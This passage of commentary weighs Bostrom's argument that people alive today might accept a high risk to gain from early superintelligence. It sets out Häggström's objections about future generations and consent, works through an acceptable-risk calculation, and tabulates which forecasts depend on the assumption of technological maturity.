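In the version of the paper on his website, Bostrom writes that it is "clear" that people now alive could expect longer lives if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the version he posted online for discussion, he uses the word "plausible" instead. "Plausible" is the better word because the result depends on how quickly a treatment would arrive and how likely people are to find one without superintelligence.

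### Whose interests count

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it considers only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade others to care about future generations. He also objects that the model counts people's well-being but largely ignores what they want. He thinks most people would refuse outright even a 1 percent risk of everyone dying in return for a chance to live to 1,000.

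The limit of 97 percent does depend heavily on leaving future generations out. Suppose someone values humanity's survival after her own death as much as V more years of her own life, and believes that humanity will survive if nobody launches. Launching is then worth it to her only when

(1 − x) × (1,400 + V) > 40 + V

The highest acceptable risk falls to 49 percent if V is 1,400 and to about 9 percent if V is 14,000, so a person can reject Bostrom's limit without caring about 10⁵⁴ life-years.

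Häggström calls Bostrom's statement that he adopts only one perspective a "deniability clause", because it would let him disown reckless conclusions that readers may act on. Bostrom has told commenters that he does not think this perspective is correct all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can make progress by working out each part separately. He notes that his earlier papers did this for the opposite perspective, which counts all possible future people. He also argues that governments already act more as if they served their present citizens than everyone who might ever live.

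This is a good defence of doing the calculation, since philosophers often study the consequences of views they don't hold. It does less to justify the surgery comparison, which readers can easily take as a description of humanity's whole situation, even though a surgeon's patient doesn't put her grandchildren's existence at risk. Bostrom accepts that concern for children favours waiting, but replies that concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, and thinks the two may roughly cancel out. That may be true for relatives now alive, but it leaves out the descendants who would never be born.

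Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Nobody could opt out of a failed launch the way a patient can refuse an operation. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree, though not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. This objection does not depend on the numbers, because even if launching raised everyone's life expectancy, it would remain a question whether a company or a government may impose the risk on people who had refused it.

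### What each forecast needs

Forecasts that mention technological maturity often depend on different assumptions. Some require the set of important capabilities to be fixed, meaning that the capabilities are determined in advance and eventually run out. Others require only that a superintelligence work quickly.

| Forecast or decision | Needs a fixed set of important capabilities? | Needs fast research after superintelligence? |
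|---|---|---|
| Long research ends with nearly every important capability | Yes | No |
| A mature civilization has few dangerous inventions left to discover | Yes | No |
| People now alive may benefit from a cure for ageing that human researchers would take centuries to find | No | Yes, in medicine |
| Several dangerous technologies may arrive within a few years | No | Yes |
| Continued research may eventually produce a black ball | No | No |
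| Developing defences before weapons reduces risk | No | No |
| The future could hold 10⁵⁴ life-years | No | No |
| A civilization will have nearly everything soon after superintelligence | Yes | Yes |

The distinction affects the forecast about dangerous inventions. Bostrom expects later ruin to be less likely partly because a mature civilization would have fewer dangerous technologies left to find. If new inventions keep becoming possible, as Kauffman's theory suggests, the civilization would have to maintain its defences forever.

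A cure for ageing requires much less than technological maturity. A patient would benefit from a treatment that reached her in time, even if a superintelligence was slow at designing spacecraft or there was always more to invent. A policymaker can therefore prepare for rapid medical progress while doubting that technological maturity is possible.

The life-year estimates don't rely on either assumption, because they depend on a few particular capabilities, such as space travel and emulation, and would hardly change if those took another million years to develop. The case for differential technological development doesn't rely on them either. A health ministry has good reason to fund vaccines before riskier virus research whether the next century brings a hundred years of progress or ten thousand.
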